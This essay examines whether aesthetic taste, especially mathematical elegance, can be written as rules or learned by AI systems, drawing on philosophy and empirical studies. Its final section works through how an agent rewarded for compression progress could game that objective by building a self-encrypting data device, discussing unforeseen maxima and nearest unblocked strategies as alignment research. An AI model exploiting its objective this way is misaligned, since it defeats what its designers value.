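The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley defended general standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics*, he wanted critics to test their claims by objective and publicly accessible methods. He held that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favour, and that other features matter through their effect on these three. A bright patch in the corner of a painting, for example, is a fault if it breaks up the composition and a merit if it makes the scene more intense.

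He argues from what it means to give a reason. If a critic praises one painting because it is unified, unity ought to count in favour of other paintings too. Otherwise it is hard to see how unity was a reason to praise the first.

One objection is that complexity can make a work worse, since adding six subplots to a simple ballad could ruin it. Beardsley can answer that the added complexity is still a merit in itself, but the subplots do harm by weakening the ballad's unity or intensity. This may be true, but it can explain away almost any counterexample unless someone can measure unity, intensity and complexity separately.

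Beardsley and Sibley disagree less than they appear to, because judging a work involves two steps. The first, which Sibley's argument concerns, goes from lines and colours to qualities such as delicacy or unity. The second, which Beardsley's criteria mainly concern, goes from those qualities to a verdict that the work is good. In a footnote, Sibley says he would also deny that "good" depends on criteria such as balance and depth, but he treats this as a separate question and doesn't argue for it. A person could consistently believe that unity is always a merit and that no description of lines and colours guarantees unity.

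That combination would let designers put Beardsley's criteria into written guidance, but not turn them into a simple program, because the system would still have to recognise unity in each work. Designers would also have to decide how much each criterion counts. Birkhoff and Beardsley both defend general standards, but they disagree about complexity. Under Birkhoff's formula, the more complex of two equally ordered patterns scores lower, whereas Beardsley would count the extra complexity in its favour.

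Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *Aesthetic concepts* (Eaton, 1998) reports that some deny any essential difference between aesthetic concepts and others, while more recent theorists think aesthetic concepts depend on social practices. On the second view, "harmony" may mean different things in different cultures, and some cultures may have no such term. Sibley's narrow claim still seems the strongest position here. A list of ordinary features that guarantees grace across many kinds of object would refute it, but Birkhoff's attempt shows how difficult it is to produce one.

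### A system that learns from cases

If Sibley is right, people learn what "delicate" means from examples and apply it to new things without a rule. A machine that learns from examples might do the same. The history of software for rating photographs fits this idea. Goree's *What Does it Take to Cross the Aesthetic Gap?* describes how researchers in 2006 trained programs on features they had chosen, such as colourfulness and the photographer's rule of thirds. Later researchers objected that such lists were never complete, and from 2014 they used neural networks that learned directly from pixels.

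Accuracy in separating high-rated from low-rated pictures in a collection of more than 250,000 photographs rose from 67 per cent in 2012, before anyone had applied such networks to the task, to 91.5 per cent in 2019. This shows that learned features can work better than chosen ones, but it does not rule out a complete list. Goree also doubts that the programs measure beauty. The highly rated examples he examined were overwhelmingly landscapes and flowers with dramatic colour, and he warns that average ratings may confuse quality with popularity.

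A sceptic could object that a trained network is itself a rule. It performs a fixed calculation on the numbers that describe a picture and returns a score, so "delicate if the score exceeds 0.9" is a condition in non-aesthetic terms. If the network were never wrong, Sibley's claim that such conditions are never sufficient for applying an aesthetic term would seem to be false.

Sibley has a partial answer. He accepts that delicacy depends on ordinary features, so he can also accept that some very complicated pattern connects the two. But he claims that people cannot use such a pattern as a reason for calling something delicate. Someone unsure whether a vase is delicate could reasonably remain unsure after hearing that a network scored it 0.93. A network might therefore track the pattern without giving anyone a condition for using the word "delicate". But this answer makes his claim less of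 an obstacle to engineers, who may need only the right outputs.

Sibley describes a man who closely resembles such a network. The man lacks taste and wants to hide it, so he studies which things people call delicate, works out generalisations and often says the right thing. Sibley insists that the man has only guessed. A slight change in an object could ruin his calculations, and someone could tell him that a clumsy vase was delicate and invent an explanation without his noticing the deception. He has no more reason to choose tasteful objects for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

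Part of this is a testable prediction. Researchers could take a drawing that experts call graceful, alter one line so that the experts no longer do, and see whether the system's judgement changes too. High accuracy on a varied collection of photographs isn't enough, because a system can separate sunsets from badly lit kitchens without detecting small differences. If a system passed the test on many unfamiliar kinds of object, it would be much harder to dismiss its judgements as guesses.

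A system trained on ratings would learn aesthetic words differently from a child. Sibley thinks children can learn these words because they already respond to things. They skip or march to music and stare at sunsets, and adults attach words to these reactions. Without such tendencies, he says, the teaching would fail. The system receives the words or scores without the reactions, so it may learn where people apply "graceful" without anything that makes grace matter to it.

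### Whether taste needs first-hand experience

Kant describes a young poet who believes his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends dislike it. He may pretend to agree with them to win their approval, but he changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement. Kant calls this independence the autonomy of taste. In 1980, the British philosopher Richard Wollheim defended a related idea, the acquaintance principle. *The Acquaintance Principle* quotes him as saying that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects, and that one person can pass them to another only within very narrow limits.

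One system might assess the beauty of a new proof by looking it up in a table of mathematicians' verdicts. Another might have no verdict on that proof, but read it and score it based on its training with other proofs. On Kant's or Wollheim's view, the first system has no taste, because every entry in its table is another person's judgement.

The trained system does better in one respect, since its score depends on the proof itself. Its training on examples doesn't disqualify it either, because Kant says that taste needs examples more than any other talent does, and that good examples help later writers find their own way without making them imitators.

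But the system is still trained to agree with its raters. If it held out against all of them, as the young poet did against his public, its developers would treat this as an error and correct it. It also probably lacks the pleasure that Kant required, so it has taste only in the sense that it is disposed to judge. Developers could let it disagree with its raters, but that would not give it this pleasure.

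Some philosophers think the acquaintance principle is too strict. Nanay, in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, asks why people should read film critics if nothing a critic writes can justify their own judgement of the film. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* reports that philosophers who reject reliance on testimony agree that it is wrong, but agree much less about why. Hopkins points out that the principle is also ambiguous. It could mean that testimony never provides aesthetic knowledge, or that it does but people who rely on it break a norm of appreciation.

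Defenders of testimony hold that someone can learn from a reliable critic that a painting they have never seen is majestic, though they still miss what they would gain by seeing it. For instance, none of the Greek painter Apelles's pictures survives, but ancient writers praised him, and it seems reasonable to believe on their word that some of the pictures were beautiful.

*The Acquaintance Principle* argues that the principle may also suit some arts better than others. Conceptual art is a common counterexample, because a description sometimes seems to convey everything that matters about a work. Sauchelli argues, however, that such cases do not refute a suitably qualified version of the principle. Proofs raise a similar difficulty, because a complete description of a proof is the proof, so someone who reads and follows the description has already experienced the proof first-hand.

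If people can gain aesthetic knowledge from testimony, they could learn that a proof was elegant from a system with a good record, even if the system had no taste. They would need evidence that it was reliable on proofs of that kind, as they would with a human critic.

Sibley says that critics rarely prove anything. They point to a line or a patch of colour, offer a comparison, repeat themselves and gesture until the other person sees what they see. An AI system could also do some of this, for example by telling a reader to notice that every column in the pairing proof adds up to n + 1. The reader would then judge the proof for themselves, as Kant required, and the system's score would give them no reason to pretend to like the proof if they still found it dull.

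## Mathematical elegance as a test case

Sibley denied that any list of ordinary features could guarantee elegance. Such a list is most likely to succeed in mathematics, because a proof is a finite text whose steps a computer can count and check for validity, and nothing about it depends on lighting or performance. If designers cannot specify elegance in proofs, they are unlikely to be able to specify it in poems.

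### Hardy's criteria and Rota's objection

The English mathematician G. H. Hardy gave the best-known description of a beautiful proof in his essay *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He looked for unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. One of his examples is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose a finite list contains every prime. The product of all the primes on the list, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. Some prime must divide this number, and that prime is missing from the list. Nothing in the question suggests constructing this number, but once it is constructed the conclusion is unavoidable, and the argument takes only three sentences.

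Of the qualities associated with elegant proofs, only economy looks easy to measure. Unexpectedness depends on what the reader expected, and someone who has taught Euclid's proof for thirty years may still find it beautiful without being surprised. A designer could use a language model to measure how improbable each step is, but a pointless step can be improbable too. The score would also depend on the model's training data.

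The mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota argued in 1997 that when mathematicians call a proof beautiful, they really value the enlightenment it gives them. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) sets out his reasoning. Understanding a proof usually takes long, careful work, but mathematicians remember it afterwards as instantaneous, like a light bulb switching on. Rota called this the light-bulb mistake. He thought that enlightenment is messy and comes in degrees, and that calling a proof beautiful lets mathematicians avoid explaining that enlightenment. The philosopher Cain Todd similarly suspects that when scientists and mathematicians praise beauty, they are judging how well something helps them know or understand.

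If Rota is right, a measure of elegance has to depend on the reader as well as the text. Designers could give people a proof that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n+1)/2, then ask them to add up 5 + 8 + 11 + 14 by the same method. A proof would score well if its readers could do this. This test would be slow and expensive, but nobody would need to define beauty.

### What mathematicians call beautiful

Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians at American universities, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it on a five-point scale. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups words people tend to rate alike.

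They found four nearly independent dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" belonged to aesthetics, while "simple" belonged to intricacy, at the opposite end from "dense" and "difficult". They set aside a fifth group, which contained words such as "careless" and "flimsy" that hardly anyone thought accurate. All five groups together accounted for only 44.7 per cent of the variation in the ratings, so the four dimensions describe the ratings only roughly.

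The correlations with "beautiful" are directly relevant to Hardy's and Rota's views. A correlation of 1 means two words rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| Elegant | 0.75 |
| Pleasing | 0.68 |
| Ingenious | 0.60 |
| Enlightening | 0.57 |
| Efficient | 0.33 |
| Minimal | 0.12 |
| Simple | 0.08 |
| Difficult | 0.08 |
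| Ugly | −0.48 |

The figures for "simple" and "difficult" are the same, and too small to distinguish from zero. This gives little support to Hardy's criterion of economy, though "ingenious" fits his criterion of unexpectedness fairly well.

Rota's view fares better, although "elegant" and "pleasing" both correlate with beauty significantly more closely than "enlightening" does. He also thought that mathematicians prefer the word "beautiful" because a proof either is beautiful or isn't, but 73 per cent of the participants chose one of the three ratings in between. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) found that undergraduates who said they understood a proof better tended to rate its aesthetics more highly, though the tendency was only moderate. Rota would expect this, but students may also believe they have understood a proof because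 they liked it.

The case against simplicity has a gap, because each participant rated a different proof, usually of a different theorem. Suppose four proofs score 4, 3, 2 and 1 for simplicity, and 3, 1, 4 and 2 for beauty. The correlation is zero. But if the first two prove an easy theorem and the last two prove a deep one, the simpler proof of each theorem is also the more beautiful. Hardy's economy concerns how much a proof achieves with its means, so testing it requires comparing proofs of the same theorem. The study is good evidence that simple proofs are not beautiful in general, but much weaker evidence about whether people prefer the simplest of several proofs of the same theorem.

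Inglis and Aberdein suggest that many mathematicians link beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one. They also warn that people are bad at explaining their own choices. In one experiment they cite, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People failed to notice the switch about three-quarters of the time, and they often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

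*Mathematicians Versus Philosophers on Mathematical Beauty* defends the mathematicians, arguing that philosophers come to the subject wanting to explain beauty away. But a mathematician may recognise a beautiful proof reliably and still be wrong about what makes it beautiful. This would favour training a system on mathematicians' choices over specifying its values from their explanations.

Equations give simplicity more support. In 1990 David Wells asked 68 mathematicians to rate 24 theorems, stated without proofs. They rated e^(iπ) = −1 and Euler's formula for solids, V + F = E + 2, among the highest and a long identity about partitions of whole numbers the lowest. Semir Zeki and colleagues (2014), in *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates*, scanned the brains of 15 mathematicians while they looked at equations they had rated. The more beautiful they found an equation,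 the more activity there was in a region of the medial orbitofrontal cortex that also responds to beautiful music and pictures. This makes it harder to claim, as Todd does, that mathematicians make no aesthetic judgement at all. But the same region responds to many kinds of reward, so the scans cannot distinguish pleasure in beauty from pleasure in understanding.

### Whether mathematicians agree about a proof

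A designer who wants one standard of elegance also needs mathematicians to agree about particular proofs. Inglis and Aberdein tested this with a proof from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection inspired by Paul Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. The theorem concerns a finite set of points that do not all lie on one line, and states that some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof, by L. M. Kelly, goes as follows:

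1. Take every line through at least two of the points, and every point that is not on that line. Choose the point P and the line ℓ that are closest together.
2. Suppose ℓ contains three of the points. Drop a perpendicular from P to ℓ. At least two of the three are on the same side of where it lands, or one of them is exactly there.
3. Call the nearer one A and the farther one B. Then A is closer to the line through P and B than P is to ℓ, which contradicts the choice in step 1. So ℓ contains exactly two points.

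The collection's editors called this proof "simply the best". *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) reports how 112 mathematicians rated it on 20 adjectives. Each mathematician's ratings produced an aesthetic score for the proof between 4 and 20. Of the mathematicians, 60.4 per cent scored it below the midpoint of 12 and only 31.5 per cent scored it above. One group of 51 rated it high for aesthetics, precision and utility. Another group of 36 rated it low on everything, especially aesthetics. Neither research area nor career stage predicted the ratings.

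The disagreement is notable, but the aesthetic score came from only four of the 20 adjectives: "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". The 20 didn't include "beautiful" or "elegant". The four words were associated with beauty in the earlier study, but someone could reasonably find Kelly's proof elegant without finding it profound.

By contrast, Sa and co-authors later asked British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates to compare the beauty of mathematical objects, and found agreement within and across the groups. These results may conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because people can agree on which of two proofs is more beautiful but disagree on whether either deserves a high score. If so, designers should collect comparisons rather than scores, as most reward models already require.

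They should also hide each judge's answers from the others. In *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, an experiment on mathematicians, Inglis and Aberdein found that aesthetic judgements of proofs tend to move towards other people's. The votes that Spangher and colleagues gathered from a question-and-answer site may be skewed in the same way, since voters on such sites can usually see the running total. A model trained on those votes may partly learn which answers got an early lead.

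People without mathematical training also agree to some extent. In 2019 the psychologist Samuel Johnson and the mathematician Stefan Steinerberger asked some people to match simple mathematical arguments with similar-seeming paintings or piano pieces, and others to rate the arguments and paintings for beauty. People agreed on the matches more often than chance would predict. Neuroscience News' *We like our math like we like our art* lists nine qualities that the researchers developed from Hardy's essay and had people rate, including clarity, simplicity and profundity. Elegance was the best predictor of beauty for both paintings and arguments, but a designer would still need to know what elegance consists of.

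### The shortest proof of the sum formula

Suppose designers adopt economy anyway and reward a system for finding the shortest valid proof of a given theorem, which avoids comparing different theorems. In Lean, the system could prove the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n in at least three ways. Line counts for these proofs are rough because they depend on how the system writes them.

- **Pairing**, in about six lines, which reverse the sum and add it to the original.
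- **Induction**, in about three lines, with a routine command doing the algebra.
- **One command**, in a single line. The command searches mathlib, finds that someone has already proved the formula, and cites the result.

The single command wins. It is valid, and a reader learns from it only that the formula is true. Mathlib's proof uses pairing, but the winning proof doesn't show that. For a specific case such as n = 100, another command could add up the hundred numbers and confirm that they total 5,050.

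Counting everything a command relies on, down to the most basic steps, would not fix the measure, because the command that does the algebra in the induction proof also expands into many small steps that no reader looks at. Which proof scored better would then depend on how programmers had written the command. Banning such commands would make the system write out algebra that any mathematician would skip, so the measure would mostly reflect how much tedious algebra a proof contains.

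A better fix is to count the setup for a reusable idea only once across all the proofs that use it. Suppose the trick of reversing a list takes five lines to set up and one line to use, while induction takes three lines every time. For k formulas of this kind, pairing takes 5 + k lines and induction takes 3k, so induction is shorter for one or two formulas and pairing is shorter for three or more. This comes closer to the reason people admire pairing, but the result now depends on which formulas the designers include.

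Each repair to the formula is reasonable, but each can rank a different proof first. Designers have to choose between the repairs by deciding whether they like the resulting rankings, so the formula reflects a judgement of elegance that they made without it.

Philosophers do something similar when they argue about explanation. In 1978 Mark Steiner used the inductive proof of this formula as an example of a proof that doesn't explain its theorem. Inglis and Aberdein object that his only evidence was his own judgement and an appeal to his readers' intuitions. They add that the ratings of Kelly's proof give reason to doubt that such intuitions are widely shared.

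Short proofs are still desirable. Inglis and Aberdein searched 1.83 million words from MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians discuss research, and found "short proof" 156 times, "elegant proof" 36 times and "beautiful proof" 23 times. A system that shortens proofs would give mathematicians something they often ask for, but its designers shouldn't describe it as having a sense of elegance.

### Beauty as a record of past success

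The philosopher of science James McAllister argues that standards of beauty in science change because scientists come to see the features of successful theories as beautiful. He calls this process the aesthetic induction. If several symmetrical theories make good predictions, physicists grow fond of symmetry and look for it in new theories. If symmetrical theories start to fail, the fondness eventually fades.

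The delay could be long. Suppose a field's liking for symmetry is a running average in which each new theory counts for a tenth. If the liking starts at 0.9 out of 1 and every new symmetrical theory fails, it takes six failures to fall below 0.5. In fundamental physics, six failures could take a whole career.

Todd objects that if beauty tracks success in this way, scientists who call a theory beautiful are really judging whether it works. That doesn't follow, since a person may come to like a food because it once satisfied their hunger, and later enjoy the taste for its own sake. McAllister's theory does imply that a sense of beauty is trustworthy only where new problems resemble the old ones.

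Many physicists have treated mathematical beauty as a guide to truth. Paul Dirac said that a really beautiful theory would necessarily turn out to be a good model of important phenomena, and Roger Penrose thought that attractive ideas had a better chance of being true than ugly ones. But the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that a preference for beautiful theories has led her field astray for decades. Her main example is supersymmetry, which pairs each known kind of particle with an undiscovered partner. Many physicists found it too beautiful to be wrong and expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the partners, but it hasn't. The case shows that when experiments are slow, physicists can spend decades on a beautiful theory without finding evidence for it. It doesn't show that beauty is a bad guide on average, since physicists also found general relativity beautiful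 and it passed its tests.

Computer-generated designs provide a different kind of evidence. In *The Future Won't Be Pretty*, Stuart describes MELVIN, a program that designs quantum physics experiments by combining pieces of laboratory equipment at random and testing the results. It found a way to produce a form of entanglement after its makers had tried for weeks without success. The physicist Aephraim Steinberg called the finished experiment gorgeous, but on reflection he credited much of its elegance to the people who had built it. He told Stuart that designs found by computer optimisation often look like "a godawful mess that happens to work". In one of his own projects, a computer produced a ragged version of a smooth control pulse that his team had designed. The ragged pulse worked better in simulations, though nobody knew why.

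Stuart concludes that a good experiment need not be beautiful. His examples show this, but they don't show that beauty is useless as a guide. As Steinberg points out, people tend to find the elegant solutions themselves, so the problems they hand to machines are the ones where looking for an elegant solution has already failed. A system trained to share scientists' taste would be least useful on those problems.

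### Hand-written and learned rules for interesting mathematics

A program that finds proofs needs a theorem to prove, and programmers have been trying for fifty years to specify which theorems and concepts are worth attention. Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from the 1970s, used 243 hand-written rules to explore set theory and number theory. It found the primes, for example, by looking at numbers with unusually few divisors. Lenat and John Seely Brown later conceded that AM owed part of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which it wrote its concepts, because small changes to a Lisp program often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

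Simon Colton and colleagues made the rules fewer and more general in HR, a program they named after Hardy and Ramanujan. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, give versions of its measures as formulas. Two of them are

applicability = examples / (examples + non-examples)

comprehensibility = 1 / (number of steps needed to construct the concept)

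Among the whole numbers from 1 to 20, eight are prime, so "prime" scores 0.4 for applicability. "Even" scores 0.5, and "equal to itself" gets a perfect 1. The other measures reward concepts that are novel, that take few inputs, or that have led to further concepts. (The formula printed for novelty gives its highest scores to the least novel concepts, which may be a slip.)

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried to learn a better measure. They built an environment called FERMAT, in which a program starts with a few definitions and combines them into new concepts and conjectures. The program earns a point each time it rediscovers one of a fixed set of known items, 180 from a number theory textbook and 67 about a finite field with 27 elements. A measure of interestingness guides its choices during each 60-second run.

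To find good measures, they had a language model write short programs, keep the ones that led to the most rediscoveries, and revise them over many rounds. They used an existing method called FunSearch and their own extension, EvoAbstract, which also saves useful pieces of code for later programs. These are the average numbers of items rediscovered per run:

| Measure guiding the search | Starting from zero and "next number" | Starting from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
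|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Comprehensibility alone | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs GPT-4o wrote without revision | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Simplicity was the best of the hand-written rules, and adding the others to it made the results worse. It helps near the start, where most of the useful concepts take few steps to build, but not in reaching deeper ones. The learned measures more than doubled simplicity's score when the program started from arithmetic. EvoAbstract scored slightly higher than FunSearch there, but its results varied widely over its four trials, so the small lead is weak evidence that it is better.

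Even the best measures led to only about 24 of the 180 items. They also scored the concept of equality far too highly, which filled the program's theories with redundant or empty statements. Because they learned from a textbook, they were rewarded for finding what people had already found interesting, and a good new concept missing from the book would have earned no reward. Unlike a neural network, however, the learned measures are short programs, so people can read them and see that they overvalue equality.

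### Whether language models find the same mathematics interesting

Language models might supply the missing judgement, since they have read far more mathematics than one textbook. *A Matter of Interest* compared 12 models with 63 people recruited online, who rated high-school competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Agreement on average ratings, measured by R² (the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other can account for), ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models. Two halves of the human group agreed at 0.72, so the best models predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people did.

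The test used only 18 problems, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" If the comparison included that problem, any judge who found it dull would get some credit towards a high score.

Because averages hide disagreement, the researchers also measured how far a model's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the whole spread of human ratings. If two people rate a problem 20 and 80 and a model rates it 50 twice, the distance is 30. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart, while most models were 15 to 22 points from the human ratings. Only Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, came close, at 12.4. A pool of four models did as well as the human halves, at 9.1.

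The models also tended to rate harder problems as more interesting. The R² between interest and difficulty averaged 0.47 in people and was 0.9 or more in models trained to reason at length. A system that chose problems by these ratings would mostly choose hard ones. The researchers also asked 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad how much qualities such as a simple and elegant statement mattered to them in finding a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale, while most models gave only one or two different answers to each question, even when asked 50 times.

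People found some problems written by language models interesting, after the researchers removed the invalid ones. But models that judged human-written problems well were not reliably good at judging machine-written ones. On the machine-written problems, the highest correlation between a model's judgments and people's was 0.34, which could easily be chance. This is a serious weakness for a system that is supposed to select from its own ideas.

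In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied what mathematicians do instead of asking them for ratings. He looked at which theorems in mathlib its contributors had marked as main results, put on lists of important theorems, or given a name. For every theorem, he computed features such as the length of its statement, its proof, and the chain of earlier results it depends on, then fitted a weight for each feature.

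To test the weights, he paired theorems that people had singled out with theorems from the same subfield that they hadn't. The weights ranked the chosen theorem higher in 78 per cent of pairs for main results and 83 per cent for listed or named theorems. No single feature did as well. A language model that saw only the statements scored between 76 and 81 per cent, and combining it with the features worked better than using either alone.

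The weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and draw on several subfields. Preferring the shortest proof would therefore be a bad rule for choosing theorems, even if it works for choosing between proofs. A short statement that needs a long proof is often a sign of depth, as with Fermat's Last Theorem.

Gangloff also found that one shared set of weights kept 91 to 99 per cent of the predictive signal for all three ways of singling out theorems. Algebraists and probabilists did not need weights of their own, though individual authors had small but stable preferences. Inglis and Aberdein seem to have found much less agreement, but they measured individuals' feelings about one proof, while Gangloff measured the prominence of theorems, mostly as judged by groups. The two results could both hold, because people who agree that a theorem matters can still disagree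 about whether its proof is beautiful.

His method fails at a finer scale. When a language model wrote duller variants of a chosen theorem, such as special cases or weaker versions, the features picked out the original only 33 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for guessing. (They did much better with the surrounding text, but its authors had written it to lead up to the theorem.) The features can help a system find a promising region, but they are poor at picking the right statement within it, and mathematicians probably use much of their taste in making that choice.

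### Scientific taste learned from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and define impact by citations. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates, then used the resulting judge to train another model to propose research ideas.

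The best judge was right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.7 per cent before the training. In mathematics it reached 89.7 per cent. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, it scored 83.1 per cent overall. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without this training, so the method mainly allowed a much smaller model to reach similar accuracy.

Tong and colleagues cite Hume's joint verdict of qualified judges in support of their definition. Citations are a weak version of that verdict, because researchers cite papers when they use a method, need a standard reference or want to dispute a claim, and fashionable topics attract citations to good and bad work alike. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the judge prefers a paper on an optimisation algorithm because such algorithms stay useful longer than ways of producing training data. This reasoning about usefulness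 is sensible, but it would not help anyone choose between a proof by pairing and a proof by induction.

Success at this task may not carry over to others either. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that leading models without special training performed close to chance at evaluating social science research. They rated it too generously and placed too much of it in the middle categories. The paper proposes training models on traces of institutions' past judgements. This would avoid the need for a written standard, but it would also teach the models whatever habits those institutions have.

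Mathematics written by AI could provide a more direct test. Gangloff reports that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, with a counterexample that mathematicians have since checked and understood, and that Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, largely on its own. In both cases the system worked towards a fixed goal within existing concepts, so its success is not evidence that it can tell which mathematics is worth doing. A valid proof also need not be elegant. Researchers could test for elegance by showing mathematicians a human proof and a machine proof of the same theorem and asking which is more beautiful. They would have to conceal who wrote each proof and how other people had voted, because mathematicians' judgements of beauty tend to follow those of others.

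## What happens when a measure of beauty is maximised

If a formula for elegance ranks a one-line citation above the pairing proof, its designers can see the mistake and correct it. A system that searches widely for the highest-scoring answer can find much stranger ones. The best-known example concerns Schmidhuber's compression progress.

### The exchange of 2009

In October 2009 Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled the exchange that followed in a 2016 talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in abridged form as *AI Alignment*. By his account, Schmidhuber proposed that an AI needs only one objective, to increase the compression of the data it observes, since science and art both do this. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that a device would do this better if it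 encrypted a regular stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key and then revealed the key, because a stream that had looked random would then have a very short description.

This is Yudkowsky's account, and it includes no reply from Schmidhuber. *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped create, tells the same story and adds that Schmidhuber considered this the most moral objective for an AI. The New Atlantis's live coverage of the talk (2009) mentions neither the exchange nor any proposal about what an AI should ultimately pursue, though its reporter may have left them out. *Driven by Compression Progress*, which Schmidhuber revised in April 2009, is more modest and accepts that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside.

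The counterexample matters even if Schmidhuber never made the stronger claim, because any agent rewarded for compression progress has a reason to build the device.

### A million zeros and a key

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. If the cipher is good, the agent cannot tell the result from coin tosses, so it needs about 1,000,000 bits to store it. Once the agent has the key, it can store just that and a program for the cipher. If the program takes 5,000 bits, the agent saves about 994,700 bits. If the device uses a new key the next day, the agent already has the program, so getting the key saves it about 999,700 bits.

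The device gives the agent reward at almost the highest possible rate, since the agent saves nearly every bit it had stored. A scientific discovery could give nearly as much reward, but only once, because the agent can then predict later data that follow the same law. A new key makes the device's next stream unpredictable again, so the agent could keep getting reward for as long as it ran.

Whether the agent earns the million bits every time depends on the compressor, because Schmidhuber's formula tests the old and new compressors on the same history, which by then includes the key. A compressor that predicts each bit only from earlier ones cannot use a key that arrives after the stream, so it improves, and the agent earns the million bits, each time the agent builds a new key into it. But a compressor that had learned to look ahead for keys would shorten the second stream without improving,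 and the agent would earn nothing. The device could prevent this by changing the cipher or hiding the key differently each time, so that the compressor always had to improve slightly and each improvement saved many bits.

The agent isn't falsifying its reward, because it does learn something that lets it describe its history more briefly. The more recent definition of interestingness as expected future progress doesn't exclude the device either. Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard a new object as most interesting when it makes possible a shorter description of what the system already has, and a key to a stored stream does that.

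### Unforeseen maxima

An unforeseen maximum is an option that scores highest on a stated objective, that its author did not think of and would not want. Arbital's schema has four parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| U | The stated objective | Bits saved |
| V | What the designer truly values | Good science and art |
| Π_N | The options the designer considers | Research, painting, composing |
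| Π_M | The options available to the AI | All of these, and the encryption device |

The designer looks through Π_N, finds that the option π₁ scores highest on U, and is pleased because π₁ is also good according to V. The AI looks through Π_M and finds π₀. The plan fails if

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] and E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the expected score of option π, and ≪ means "much less than".

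Arbital suggests that people miss options like π₀ because, when they look for ways to reach a goal, they look for ones they would also like. Someone who asks how an AI might compress its observations thinks of studying physics before encrypting zeros. Tests may not reveal the problem either. An agent whose world contained only paintings and theorems would earn its reward by studying them, and its designers might conclude that it loved art and discover their mistake only after giving it a computer.

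Arbital also argues that a simple objective will almost always miss what people value, just as no 1,000-byte program is likely to reproduce *Hamlet*. This is a good argument against using a short formula as an AI's only objective. It is a weaker argument against using one for taste, because other parts of the system can handle honesty and safety, provided they can overrule the formula.

### Looks's repair

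Banning encryption wouldn't solve the problem, because the system would tend to move to the most similar option that the ban leaves open, a pattern MIRI calls "nearest unblocked strategy". Here that option could be a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short number called a seed into a long sequence that looks random.

Moshe Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits this version of the objection to Steve Rayhawk. The agent records 2^n bits that a pseudorandom generator has produced from an unknown n-bit seed, then reads the seed. It now needs to store only about n bits instead of about 2^n. If n is 40, it saves roughly a trillion bits, but most people would find this very dull.

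Looks shows that the size of the reward depends on how the agent measures the cost of a description:

- **Length alone.** The agent could store a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces the start of the sequence. This program is about as short as one that contains the seed, so learning the seed earns nothing.
- **Length plus the logarithm of running time.** *Driven by Compression Progress* offers this as an alternative. Trying every seed takes about n × 2^n steps, and learning the seed saves only about log n, or 5 bits when n is 40.

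Both results assume an agent that could try every seed. Schmidhuber designed the drive for agents with limited computing power. These agents would have to store the whole sequence, so their reward remains enormous.

Even for an ideal agent, counting the running time helps less than it first appears. For a key of k bits and a stream of N bits, the same reasoning gives a saving of about k + log k − log N, if no method is faster than trying every key. With a 256-bit key and a million zeros, the saving is 256 + 8 − 20 = 244 bits, which is a great improvement on a million. But a device with a 100,000-bit key would still give a saving of about 100,000 bits.

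Looks therefore proposes weighted compression progress, in which the designers would give pseudorandom sequences a weight of zero and things such as books and pictures of faces more weight. He admits that this is less elegant but thinks it may be more practical.

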